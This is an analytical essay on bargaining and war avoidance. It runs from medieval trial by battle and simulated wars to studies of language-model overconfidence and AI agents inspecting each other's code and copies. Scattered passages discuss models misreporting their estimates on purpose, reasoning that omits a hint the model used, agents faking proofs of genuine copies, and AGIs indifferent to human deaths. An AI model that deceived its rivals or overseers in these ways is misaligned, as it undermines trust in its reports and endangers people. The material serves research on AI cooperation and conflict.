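*Trial by Battle* (Leeson, 2011) distinguishes combat between the champions of enemy armies, which was meant to reduce the losses from war, from the trials by battle that English courts used to settle land disputes. Trial by battle was the main procedure for such disputes from the Norman Conquest in 1066 until 1179. When the evidence did not show who owned the land, the court ordered the parties' champions to fight each other, on the official grounds that God would help the rightful owner's champion.

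The rules made clear who had won, unlike at Thyrea. A champion won by killing his opponent or making him say "craven". If both were still fighting when the stars came out, the sitting tenant's champion won. In later trials, officials forbade spectators to help either fighter by word or gesture. A losing champion who survived paid a £3 fine for perjury and could never be a witness again.

At first, a claimant's champion was supposed to be a witness who knew the claim was true. According to the Library of Congress (2018), he had to swear that he had direct knowledge of it or that his dying father had told him to defend it. The requirement led to many false oaths. In the thirteenth century, William of Cookham apparently worked as a champion for hire. The courts usually ignored such hiring, and in 1275 they dropped the requirement.

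Better champions charged more. In the thirteenth century, the Abbot of Glastonbury agreed to pay Henry of Fernberg £20, with the last instalment due if he landed a single blow. John of Smerill would have earned £8, and only if he won. Another abbot hired seven champions for one dispute over fishing rights, so that his opponent would have to hire a second-rate one.

Leeson therefore treats the trial as an auction in which both parties pay their bids, win or lose. He assumes that each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on champions. If the land is worth *vD* to the claimant and *vT* to the tenant, the claimant spends *vD*²*vT*/(*vD* + *vT*)² and the tenant spends *vT*²*vD*/(*vD* + *vT*)². Suppose these values are £30 and £20. The claimant then spends £7.20 and the tenant £4.80, so the claimant has a 60% chance of winning. In an ordinary auction, the claimant would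 have to pay about £20 to outbid the tenant. Leeson argues that trial by battle tended to give land to whoever valued it more, at a time when feudal law made land hard to sell. He also argues that it left less money than an ordinary auction would for people who stirred up false claims.

The evidence for this is limited. Leeson has no data on total spending on champions. The contracts above date from after 1179, and some of the detailed descriptions of the ceremony are later still. He infers that false claims were not rampant because few people kept a champion permanently on hire. But he accepts that many may have been unable to afford one, or may have found it easy to hire one when needed.

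For rivals close to war, trial by battle is mostly an example of what to avoid. A hired champion's skill reflects how much his employer can pay, which may have little to do with the strength of the employer's army. If a weak side can hire as good a champion as a strong side can, each has an even chance of winning the trial, and the strong side will prefer war. The trial may also be expensive. In Leeson's model, two parties who value the prize equally each spend a quarter of its value, whereas war in the two-type example costs each side only a tenth. The rivals would have to limit each side's spending and require champions to come from the armies they represent.

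### Simulated war

Two governments, or two AI systems, could instead simulate their war on a computer and accept the simulated winner as the real one. Nobody would die, and the simulation could include every ship, soldier and factory. But the rivals would have to agree on the rules that turn these inputs into a result.

During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester set out two simple rules that show how much this matters. In hand-to-hand fighting, an army's strength is its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by their number. If every soldier can shoot at any enemy, it is their effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. Suppose A has 1,200 soldiers, and B has 1,000 who are each 1.3 times as effective. B is stronger under the hand-to-hand rule, by 1,300 to 1,200, but A is stronger under the shooting rule, by 1,440,000 to 1,300,000. So the two sides could agree on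 every fact about the armies and still want different simulators.

The rivals with the untried guns would have this problem. A simulator based on the firepower theory gives A a 0.8 chance of winning, and one based on the mobility theory gives A a 0.4 chance. They could choose between the simulators at random, but A would want the firepower simulator to have at least a 65% chance of being chosen, and B would accept at most 35%. Once both sides know what a simulator assumes, running it is another lottery with known odds. A real battle with the guns is different because its result depends on which theory is true, and each side expects the result to favour its own theory.

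A simulation also tests only a description of each army, and a weak side can describe itself as strong. Unless both sides can check the inputs, the simulation has the same problem as the sealed notes given to the clerk. A side that leaves out a secret weapon lowers its own chance, but it may still do so to save the weapon for a later dispute, or to stop its rival from seeing the weapon and changing plans before the simulation runs. Both sides should therefore submit their plans before either can see the other's, perhaps to a sealed judge.

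Military wargames show how hard it can be to accept an unwelcome result. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their plan in a tabletop game. An umpire rolled dice and ruled that two of their aircraft carriers had been sunk, but the admiral in charge overruled him and put one back in play. In the real battle, the Americans sank all four carriers that Japan sent to attack the island. In Millennium Challenge, an American exercise in 2002, the officer playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and continued the exercise.

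These games were for planning and training, so restarting them could be reasonable. Two cases also cannot show how often wargames predict the winner. But if a game were to decide the fate of a province, neither side could be allowed to control the umpire or restart it. The game would not have to predict the winner very accurately. Errors that help each side equally often only make the result more like a coin toss, which strong sides can tolerate up to a point. It is more serious if both sides know that an error will favour A, because B will then refuse to take part.

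Rivals could also fight a real war over a small part of the stakes, such as 1% of a territory, and let the winner take the rest. The whole territory would then depend on the small war, so each side would want to send its entire army. The rivals would need strict limits on the forces they send, in proportion to the size of each army if the result is to reflect the difference in numbers.

If the small war were only meant to show who was stronger, each side would have reason to hold back. A's secret weapon, for example, raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8 if B is surprised, but only to 0.6 if B has prepared. Using it in a war over 1% of the territory would gain A an expected 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003 of the whole, but would reduce its chance of winning the main war by 0.2. A would therefore keep the weapon hidden, and the result would lead B to underestimate A. If the small war decides everything,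 A has no reason to save the weapon.

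## How well language models judge whether they would win

Unlike a trial of strength, a settlement lottery requires the rivals to roughly agree about who would win. AI agents negotiating a lottery would each need to estimate their chance of winning the fight, and the two estimates would have to be close enough for both agents to accept the same odds. Most current agents run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. Researchers have asked such models to estimate their chances of winning debates, finishing programming jobs and finding an opponent's hidden piece in chess.

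### Debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten large language models (LLMs), including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate six policy motions in pairs. Each of the 60 debates had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The models wrote their openings without seeing each other's, and in later rounds they could read all the earlier speeches. After every speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory, which the experimenters treated as its estimated probability of winning.

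Only one side can win a debate, so accurate bets would average 50. The opening bets averaged 72.9 and the closing bets 83.3. Prasad and Nguyen then ran three more sets of debates in which every model faced an identical copy of itself and was told that its opponent was equally capable. In one of these sets, each model could also see its opponent's bets. In another, the instructions gave its chance of winning as exactly 50%.

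| | Mean opening bet | Mean closing bet | Both sides above 75 | Optimism gap at the close | War cost each side would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Identical copies | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Identical copies that see each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Identical copies told their chance is 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% | 0.14 | 0.07 |

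The last two columns treat the bets as win estimates for a war. Two sides that both put their chances at 0.833 have an optimism gap of 0.67, so no lottery suits both unless war would cost each of them at least a third of the prize. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize, a lottery can suit both only if their estimates average 0.6 or less. On average, only the copies that knew their exact chance ended below that level. If the prize were so valuable that war would cost each side only 0.02 of it, even those copies would have been too optimistic.

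Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have more than a 75% chance of winning. That is true of the actual chances, but two high bets in a single debate don't prove that either model made a mistake. In the two-type example, two strong sides each have good reason to estimate their chance at 0.65. If the models were well calibrated, though, debates between two doubtful sides would balance these cases, and the average estimate across all debates would be 50%. The rise in confidence during the debates is also hard to defend, because the two models shared more and more evidence, which should have brought them closer to agreement about who would win.

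Telling models to consider why their opponent could win helped somewhat, as the average bet then rose only from 67.0 to 70.1. Litigants in Babcock's experiment showed a similar but much larger effect when they listed their own weaknesses. With the models' closing bets, war would still have to cost each side 0.2 for both to prefer the lottery to fighting.

Bets on a debate could be less careful than bets on a war. The models lost nothing by betting too high, and they had little solid evidence about what would decide the result, whereas a general staff can count guns. Even the experimenters could not say reliably who had won, because their AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. The debates do resemble a war in one respect, because the experimenters assigned each model a side to argue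 for, and an agent that bargains for a government would have a side too.

### Predicting success at a task

Programming problems have clearer results than debates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

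Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also worked on 499 longer software repairs and were asked after each step for a new estimate of their chance of success. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this test, became substantially less overconfident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found large errors in newer models' judgments of 100 difficult repairs. Each model reviewed a finished repair by another copy of itself and estimated the chance that the repair worked.

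| | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates. Ordinary reviewers gave at least a 0.7 chance of working to 72% of the repairs that failed, while reviewers looking for bugs did so for 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the ordinary estimates afterwards with a formula cut the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01, while asking the model to look for bugs cut it only to 0.30. Rescaling could not make the model any better at telling good repairs from bad ones.

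Models that are overconfident in this way can still agree with each other. Before any work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. If two such models judged a third party's chances, they might agree on odds that were badly wrong. In a contest between the two, each would overestimate its own chances, so their estimates would diverge.

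Some models judge themselves much better when they answer questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave a probability that each answer was right. Some questions required arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others asked for facts that a model could only guess, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with a minute per question and internet access. Five models scored worse than random guessing.

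Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question. If two rivals were both underconfident about winning, the range of odds acceptable to both would widen. But judging whether one's answer to a question with four fixed choices is right is much easier than judging how a long piece of work will turn out, and a war is more like the long piece of work.

A rival's secrets are also harder to judge. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) had models play a form of chess in which each player can secretly choose which piece the opponent must capture to win. On every turn, the model estimated the probabilities of where the opponent's special piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being the special one, and only one was. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in four of eight such captures, and GPT-5 mini in two of 14. The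 models should not have been confident at all, because the opponent was a simple program that moved its special piece almost unpredictably. Even a purpose-built tracking program could not reliably do better than giving every possibility the same probability. Flash-Lite also had by far the worst score in *ConfidenceBench*, so it is a poor guide to other models.

Stronger models have since replaced the ones in all these tests, and the evidence on whether newer models are better calibrated is mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that larger models of the same generation were better calibrated, and that GPT-5 improved from 0.141 to 0.117 when it reasoned for longer. But Flash-Lite was also one of the newer models they tested. The debate figures from 2025 are therefore weak evidence about the size of the optimism gap between today's agents. Models were still overconfident about long tasks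 in early 2026, and testing is needed to show whether that has changed.

### Whether stated estimates guide choices

A high stated estimate would prevent a settlement only if the agent acted on it. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their estimates by offering them a series of nine programming contracts that each paid a dollar for a correct program and charged a dollar for an incorrect one. They chose the tasks so that a model could do half of them. The models' decisions were consistent with maximising expected utility given their stated chances of success, but they lost money or made none, mainly because those chances were too high.

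Experience improved some models' decisions. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, which is the right number, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Sonnet improved mostly by becoming more cautious, since its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. This caution might not help with a settlement lottery, because a model that declines a contract keeps its money, while a side that declines a lottery goes to war, which is also a gamble.

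Other tests found a weaker link between models' beliefs and their actions. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) found that models in a betting market, including accurate and well-calibrated ones, often did not bet in the direction of their own beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models failed to choose the best actions given their beliefs, even after stating those beliefs.

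Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, measured how much a model's stated probability leaves out of what influences its choices. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients. In one conversation a model estimated the chance that the patient had a disease, and in a separate one it chose whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. The choice helped predict the true diagnosis even when the estimate was already known, which would not happen if the estimate captured everything that influenced the choice. Adding the choice reduced prediction error by about 5% for GPT-5 with long reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

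The stronger models' estimates therefore summarized fairly well what guided their decisions. But the patients had nothing to gain from a model's answer, and Yamin and colleagues note that their tests would not detect a sophisticated model that misreported on purpose. A model bargaining over a prize would have a reason to misreport.

Across 12 models and 38 tasks, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' reports of their ability and of the effort a task required predicted success better than their stated confidence. It may therefore be better to ask models about ability and effort than about confidence.

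### Revising after hearing another agent

The agreement theorems describe rivals who update by Bayes' rule when they hear each other's estimates, but language models do so only roughly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation as evidence accumulated, for example in a game of twenty questions. After only a few pieces of evidence, the models' probabilities had moved far from the correct ones, and relying on them cut the success rate by at least 30%. The loss was much smaller when the models could reason before answering.

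Discussion can also raise confidence without improving the answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that confidence in groups of models rose by 5.5 points when the group ended with the right answer and by 10.5 points when it ended with a wrong one. The groups with wrong answers still finished close to 90% confident. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that confidence tracked correctness less closely when copies of small open models debated than when each copy checked its work alone. On one set of hard arithmetic problems, copies of a Ministral model reported 98% confidence on average after debating but were right 14% of the time.

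Confident speakers are also more persuasive. In the two-model debates in *CRAwDAD* (2025), a model was more likely to change its answer if its opponent was more confident, and it often became more confident after changing. This can be useful when the models are partners, and debate corrected 577 answers that the first speaker had got wrong while more than 90% confident. But if the models were rivals, the weaker one could gain by sounding sure of victory.

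Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, studied what partners should tell each other when neither can share everything it knows. They proved that exchanging probabilities can work where naming the likelier outcome fails. In one of their examples, applied here to a war, A knows two facts and B knows one, and A's chance of winning depends on how the three facts combine.

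1. A says 0.70, which reveals its first fact.
2. B combines that with its own fact and says 0.55.
3. A works out B's fact, adds its second one and says 0.45.

If A and B named only the likelier winner, A would say "A" and B would agree, since 0.55 is still above one half. A would learn nothing from B's answer and would repeat its own, so they would never discover that B is the favourite.

Shi and colleagues then gave pairs of models small mazes with one correct route. Each model saw half of the squares, and over four rounds the two took turns sending either a proposed move or a probability for every possible move. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini on 30 mazes, ten times each. Stating probabilities worked slightly better than naming a move for GPT-4.1-mini and no better for the other three. Sending the whole response, including its reasoning, worked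 worst. The two models tested this way solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% when it saw the full map.

The probabilities became useful once the researchers trained a small program on 100 other mazes to calibrate each reported probability in light of the previous message. After four rounds, this at least doubled every model's success rate compared with uncorrected probabilities. Part of the improvement had little to do with pooling information, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule that replaced any preference for up or left did about as well as the trained program. For GPT-5, the program did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which suggests that it preserved some real information in the probabilities.

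This kind of correction could shrink an optimism gap caused by consistent overconfidence. If both sides' models tend to overstate their chances by 20 percentage points, subtracting 20 points from each estimate reduces the gap by 40 points. But the correction, like Collina's calibration method, needs a record of past outcomes, which rivals seldom have. The partners in the maze also had the same goal, whereas a rival who knew that the other side would subtract 20 points could report a number 20 points higher.

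## Whether AI agents that share models or inspect each other would agree

To reach the same forecast of a war, two AI agents need a common prior and some way to check each other's disclosures, as well as good reasoning. Even then, they have to choose one value of *q* from a range that suits both. Some optimists about advanced AI expect that sufficiently rational agents would never fight a war, because they would share what they know, arrive at the same forecast, and settle at odds that match it, but rationality alone is not enough for this.

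### Two copies of one model

Suppose A and B both use the same language model to estimate who would win. A model's answers depend on its weights, the numbers set during training, so two copies with the same weights respond to the same input in the same way, apart from some random variation in wording. If both copies read one file containing everything the two governments know, their estimates will nearly match, so the shared weights serve as a common prior for that file.

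In practice the copies would seldom read the same file, because each would see its own side's secrets. Two strong sides could therefore still be too optimistic to settle, as in the two-type example. Each copy would also work under its own government's instructions. An instruction to argue for A is no evidence that A would win, but in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, identical copies with opposing roles both expected to win. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) cites evidence that models become less accurate after superficial changes to a familiar problem, so A and B would also have to agree on the exact wording of the question and the order of the documents.

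Governments may also fine-tune their copies by training them further on their own material. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the firepower theory of the untried guns. A trains its copy on manuals that praise firepower, which raises the probability to 0.9, while B trains its copy on manuals about mobility, which lowers it to 0.1. A's copy now puts A's chance of winning at 0.76 and B's copy puts it at 0.44, the same estimates the human rivals made.

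The two sides could go back to the original model, which puts A's chance at 0.6. But with war costs of 0.1, A needs at least 0.66 and B will concede at most 0.54, so both would reject 0.6 unless they came to doubt their own training. Hanson's argument gives them a reason for that doubt if the choice of manuals had nothing to do with which theory is true. The AI agents have an advantage over two generals from rival academies because both sides can still query the original model, while nobody can ask a general what he would have thought before his training.

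### Agreement on a wrong number

Even models from different companies may make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 yes-or-no questions. Correlations this high can arise even when the estimates are unrelated, because each error is the estimate minus the result, and the result is the same for all three models. For example, if half of the events happened, two forecasters who picked their estimates independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25, would have errors that correlate at 0.8.

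Matching wrong answers are better evidence than matching right ones that two models are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined three datasets, the largest covering 349 models, and found that models often give the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. Random guesses among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models agreed on errors more often if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so better models may not give two governments more independent opinions.

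A matching estimate from a rival's model is therefore weak confirmation. If two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 94% of the time. If they are copies that always agree, their shared answer is right only 80% of the time. Chang and Chang similarly point out that agreement among repeated samples from one model may reflect the model rather than the world.

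A shared error could make the settlement bad for one side. Suppose both models estimate A's chance of winning at 0.8 when it is really 0.6, and the rivals hold a lottery at 0.8. B gets a 0.2 chance of the prize, although war would have been worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to it. B would have refused the lottery if it had known the true chance.

### What inspection could reveal

An AI agent's behaviour depends on its code, so a rival may be able to predict that behaviour by reading the code or running a copy in simulation. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) argues that this is an important difference between AI agents and people, and shows that being able to simulate an agent beforehand can increase trust and cooperation.

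A could run a copy of B's agent and offer it different lottery odds. Suppose the copy accepts any *q* up to 0.45 and chooses war above that. B may put its chance of winning the war at 0.65 with war costs of 0.1, or at 0.60 with war costs of 0.05, since both give the same limit. A can make an acceptable offer without knowing which. To improve its own estimate of who would win, A would need to know much more, including the evidence behind B's estimate.

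Inspection also affects who gets the better terms. Suppose both sides would accept a lottery that gives A anywhere from a 0.4 to a 0.6 chance of winning. If A learns B's limit by inspecting B's agent, A can insist on 0.6. But B could respond by building an agent that will fight rather than give A more than 0.4, and then letting A inspect it. A would then do best to accept 0.4. Being open to inspection can therefore help or hurt a side, depending partly on whether it can still change its agent before the rival looks.

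Even with a copy of B's agent, A's inspectors might learn only what the agent believes about B's tanks, and the tanks could be dummies. A government with weak forces could even brief its own agent falsely, so that the agent believes its side is strong and passes every test of its honesty. A would then have to inspect B's forces as well as its agent.

Some choices are also impossible to predict from a copy of an agent. If B's agent will decide where to place its guns by measuring a random physical process, A can learn the probabilities but not the result. This doesn't prevent them from agreeing on the odds, because B doesn't know the result beforehand either. Long computations are a bigger problem, because a copy may take as long as the original to reach a decision.

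Inspection works best on short programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what happens in every pairing of eight small programs that can read each other's code. A proof-writing agent built on Claude models produced some of the proofs. An AI agent could let a program like these bargain for it, and its rival could read the whole program.

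But a readable program doesn't guarantee honesty. If B's program accepts only a *q* of 0.35 or less, A can verify that B will stick to this limit, but not that B really expects to do that well in a war. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games by submitting programs that their opponents could read. Some of the strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive.

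Reading an estimate directly from a large model's weights would be more informative, but nobody can yet do this reliably. Chang and Chang accept that researchers have found structures inside models that resemble representations of the world, and evidence that models plan ahead. But they argue that these structures don't tie each claim to its evidence in a form that an outsider can check. A model's written reasoning is not a safe substitute. In one experiment they cite, reasoning models that had used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning less than half the time.

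### Whether the copy is genuine

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with abilities at least as broad as a person's. One reason for optimism is that such agents could copy themselves and let rivals examine the copies for as long as they liked. However, the rival would have to know that the copy was genuine, and an agent able to invent a way to prove this might also be able to fake the proof.

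The proof need not be perfect. In the two-type example, suppose each side shows its rival a copy of its agent, and a genuine copy reveals whether the side is strong. Strong sides show genuine copies. Weak sides try to pass off doctored ones that make them look strong, and each succeeds with probability *f*. A rival that looks strong is then really weak with probability *f*/(1 + *f*), so a strong side facing it estimates its own chance of winning at

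0.5 + 0.3 × *f*/(1 + *f*).

With war costs of 0.1, the strong side accepts a fair coin if this estimate is at most 0.6, so two strong sides would settle as long as no more than half of all forgeries succeed (*f* ≤ 0.5). If war costs each side only 0.02, they would settle only if no more than one forgery in 14 succeeds.

Trusted hardware could certify which program a machine is running, as in the sealed judge. But the certificate covers only that machine. B could run the inspected agent on it while a different system commands the missiles, or retrain the agent the day after the inspection. A would also have to check that the certified agent controls B's forces and will keep controlling them.

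Giving a rival a copy of an AI agent is risky even when both sides are honest, because the rival can keep the copy, practise bargaining against it and search for inputs that fool it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that making commitments depend on an opponent's strategy or source code may be impractical, because the agents have to reveal that information and their commitments may be incompatible.

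Optimists reply that instead of exchanging copies, the agents could build a new agent together, with each watching every step, and give it control of both sides' forces. Each side would then know what is inside the new agent, but could still doubt that the other had handed over all its forces.

### Choosing a prior in advance

Agents from different developers may have no shared original model to go back to. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) uses the term "prior selection problem" for the difficulty of giving them a common prior. A complicated agent could reasonably start from many different priors, especially about other agents' secrets, and developers who work separately have no reason to choose the same one.

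In Clifton's example, A threatens B with damage worth 100 unless B hands over something worth 20. B can't tell from A's words whether A has bound itself to carry out the threat or is bluffing. B should give in if it puts the probability that A is bound above 0.2. Now suppose B puts it at 0.1, but A thinks B puts it at 0.3. A expects B to give in and binds itself to the threat. B refuses, and A carries it out, which is the worst outcome for both. A would not have made the threat if both had used 0.1 and known it, and B would have given in if both had used 0.3. So agents can be harmed by misjudging each other's priors, even if they have accurate information about each other's weapons.

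The developers could avoid this by building one agent together, or by designing their separate agents to draw the same conclusions from the same public evidence. Clifton thinks full coordination may be unrealistic, but that developers might still agree on a procedure for the highest-stakes disputes. Averaging the agents' estimates would not be enough, because each agent would have reason to misreport its own. In the dispute over the guns, the honest estimates of 0.76 and 0.44 average 0.6. If B claimed that A had no chance, the average would fall to 0.38.

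Clifton suggests agreeing on a formula that measures how well a probability fits evidence both agents have seen, and then using the probability that fits best. This leaves less room for lying, because neither agent reports an opinion. But the formula can't choose between the firepower and mobility theories, which fit the twenty earlier battles equally well, so the developers would also need a tie-breaking rule. Weighting the two theories equally, for example, would give A a 0.6 chance of winning the lottery.

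Once the dispute had begun, both sides would rather fight than accept 0.6. They might have agreed to the rule years earlier, when neither knew which side would buy the guns and both expected the rule to save them from several wars. For the rule to hold in this dispute, they would have had to bind themselves to it then.

In the comments on *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, one reader objects that developers who could coordinate this closely could deploy a single agent, and that the real problem is that agents don't know who their partners are. Another reader answers that developers may be able to coordinate on far fewer details than their agents will need, even if each agent knows a good deal about its partner. The second reader seems right about disputes like the one over the guns, because two governments might agree on a rule for weighing theories but be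 unwilling to share an army.

### Merging two models of the dispute

*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes a way for agents to build a shared model when a dispute arises. Each agent reports its own model of the situation, including what each side stands to gain or lose. If the reports are close enough, the agents combine them and accept the combined model's solution. Otherwise, they go back to acting on their own models.

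The possibility of refusal gives each side a reason to report honestly. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, war would lower each side's payoff by 0.25, and A's odds in the lottery are the average of the two sides' reports of A's chance. B reports honestly, and A thinks B's report is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. If B had to accept any average, A would claim to be certain of victory and expect odds of 0.75. Now suppose B refuses to merge, and fights, whenever the reports differ by more than 0.2. A then does best by reporting 0.6.

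| A's report | Odds if B reports 0.4 | Odds if B reports 0.5 | Odds if B reports 0.6 | Average value to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | war | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | war | war | 0.70 | 0.47 |

War is worth 0.35 to A, so A now does best by being honest. But if B's honest estimate were 0.3, the two sides would fight under this rule even though neither had lied. A stricter cutoff leaves less room for exaggeration but causes more of these fights. Clifton accepts that agents who exchange unverifiable reports in this way will sometimes fail to agree on a model.

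Like the arbitrator who refuses a draw to two strong sides, B must keep its word and refuse even when that leaves it worse off. If A reports a 0.7 chance of winning and B puts A's chance at 0.4, a lottery using the average gives B a 0.45 chance of the prize, whereas B values war at only 0.35. Clifton therefore has the developers build the rule into their agents beforehand.

Clifton's illustration is a noisy version of Chicken, a game in which two agents each choose to press a claim or yield, and they clash if both press. The agents want the outcome with the highest total payoff, in which one particular agent presses and the other yields. But each sees the payoffs with a random error, so they may disagree about which of them should yield. If each acts on its own model, both press in a quarter of games.

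With the merging method, each agent may distort the payoff it reports by up to 0.5 in its own favour. The agents average their reports if the reports differ by less than 4, a cutoff that Clifton found by trial and error. Clifton simulated the game 1,000 times and treated the developers as players who each choose how much their agent should distort. This produced a single equilibrium. The demonstration is small, and Clifton calls it a massive idealisation because real developers will not choose their agents this way.

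A merged model can be wrong. For example, agents that both underestimate the chance of a false alarm might agree to put nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert. Training agents to write down explicit goals and maximise them during negotiations could encourage them to do the same elsewhere, which may be dangerous. Developers also still have to coordinate on the method.

### When capable agents would still fight

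Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni divide the ways AGIs might fight into two groups. In the first, war is costly by the agents' own standards, and all of them would have preferred some other outcome, but they lack the abilities to avoid it. An agent might learn to wage war before it learns to prove its strength or bind itself to a bargain. In the second, war is terrible for people but not for the agents. An AI that ignored human deaths might put its war costs at only 0.001 of the prize. Two such agents could settle only if their optimism gap were no more than 0.002, so even slightly different forecasts would lead them to fight.

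Agents can also fight when they agree on the forecast. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.8, and that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Both would then accept any lottery that gives A a chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.9. A could ask for 0.8, or bind itself to accept nothing below 0.88. If A binds itself and B gives way, A gets 0.88. If B has already bound itself to a lower figure, they fight and A gets 0.7. Committing to 0.88 is better for A than a certain 0.8 if A thinks the chance that B will give way is above 0.1/0.18, or about 56%. B can reason the same way and bind itself to concede at most 0.72. If each is confident enough that the other will yield, both commit and they fight.

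Even agents designed to be fair could clash. Nash's solution and the war's own odds differ when war costs are unequal, and one agent might insist on the first while the other insists on the second. In work by the Center on Long-Term Risk, agents trained separately with the same learning algorithm often failed to coordinate in a game where two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. They had no such trouble in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where one cooperative outcome stands out. A shared training method was therefore not enough when the agents ranked several good outcomes differently.

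DiGiovanni centres the 2026 model of AI bargaining on such commitments. Each agent can bind itself gradually before the bargaining begins, for example by ruling out some offers now and later choosing a complete program, which can respond to the rival's program. One such program might demand everything if it can prove that the rival would eventually concede, and otherwise insist on at least half. An agent may even refuse to learn what its rival has committed to, so that the rival gains nothing by committing first. If both agents do this, their demands may be incompatible.

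The model doesn't assume that agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments or that they reach an equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) also allows for mistaken beliefs about a rival's program. Earlier studies were mostly about which pairs of programs would be in equilibrium, such as two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Those results show that peaceful pairs exist, but not that two developers would pick programs from the same pair.

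One remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every side at least as well off as it would have been, however the agents would otherwise have bargained. The agents could keep their demands but agree that if these clash, they will hold a trial of strength or a simulated war instead of a real one. They can see that this helps without estimating how often their demands will clash. But making a clash less harmful may also lead them to demand more. If a trial has the same odds as the war but reduces A's payoff by 0.02 instead of 0.1, a clash is worth 0.78 to A, and A will demand 0.88 even if it thinks the chance that B gives way is just over 20%. The agents would therefore also have to commit not to raise their demands because a clash has become less harmful, and prove that they would have made the same demands without the agreement.

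### Judging how strong an AI is

Goldstein gives several reasons why people would struggle to predict who would win a war between humans and AIs. No such war has happened before, and the fighting might be over computer networks rather than territory. People can't convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of victory. Biological weapons might be useless against machines, though machines could have weaknesses of their own. AI systems also act in surprising ways in conditions that developers haven't tested, and they make decisions much faster than people do.

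If neither side has any idea who would win, both may put their chance of winning at 0.5 and agree to toss a coin. Goldstein answers that humans and AIs may analyse evidence in different ways and so disagree. People may also be overconfident, because many think of AI as a tool and may not take seriously the idea that it could win. Bluffing has more effect when so little is certain.

Two AI agents would avoid some of these problems. They would think at similar speeds, share many weaknesses and have no reason to dismiss each other as mere tools. If they used the same model, they might also analyse evidence in similar ways, which Goldstein wants developers to aim for between AIs and people. But they too would lack a record of similar wars, so they would have to rely heavily on their priors, like the rivals with the untried guns.

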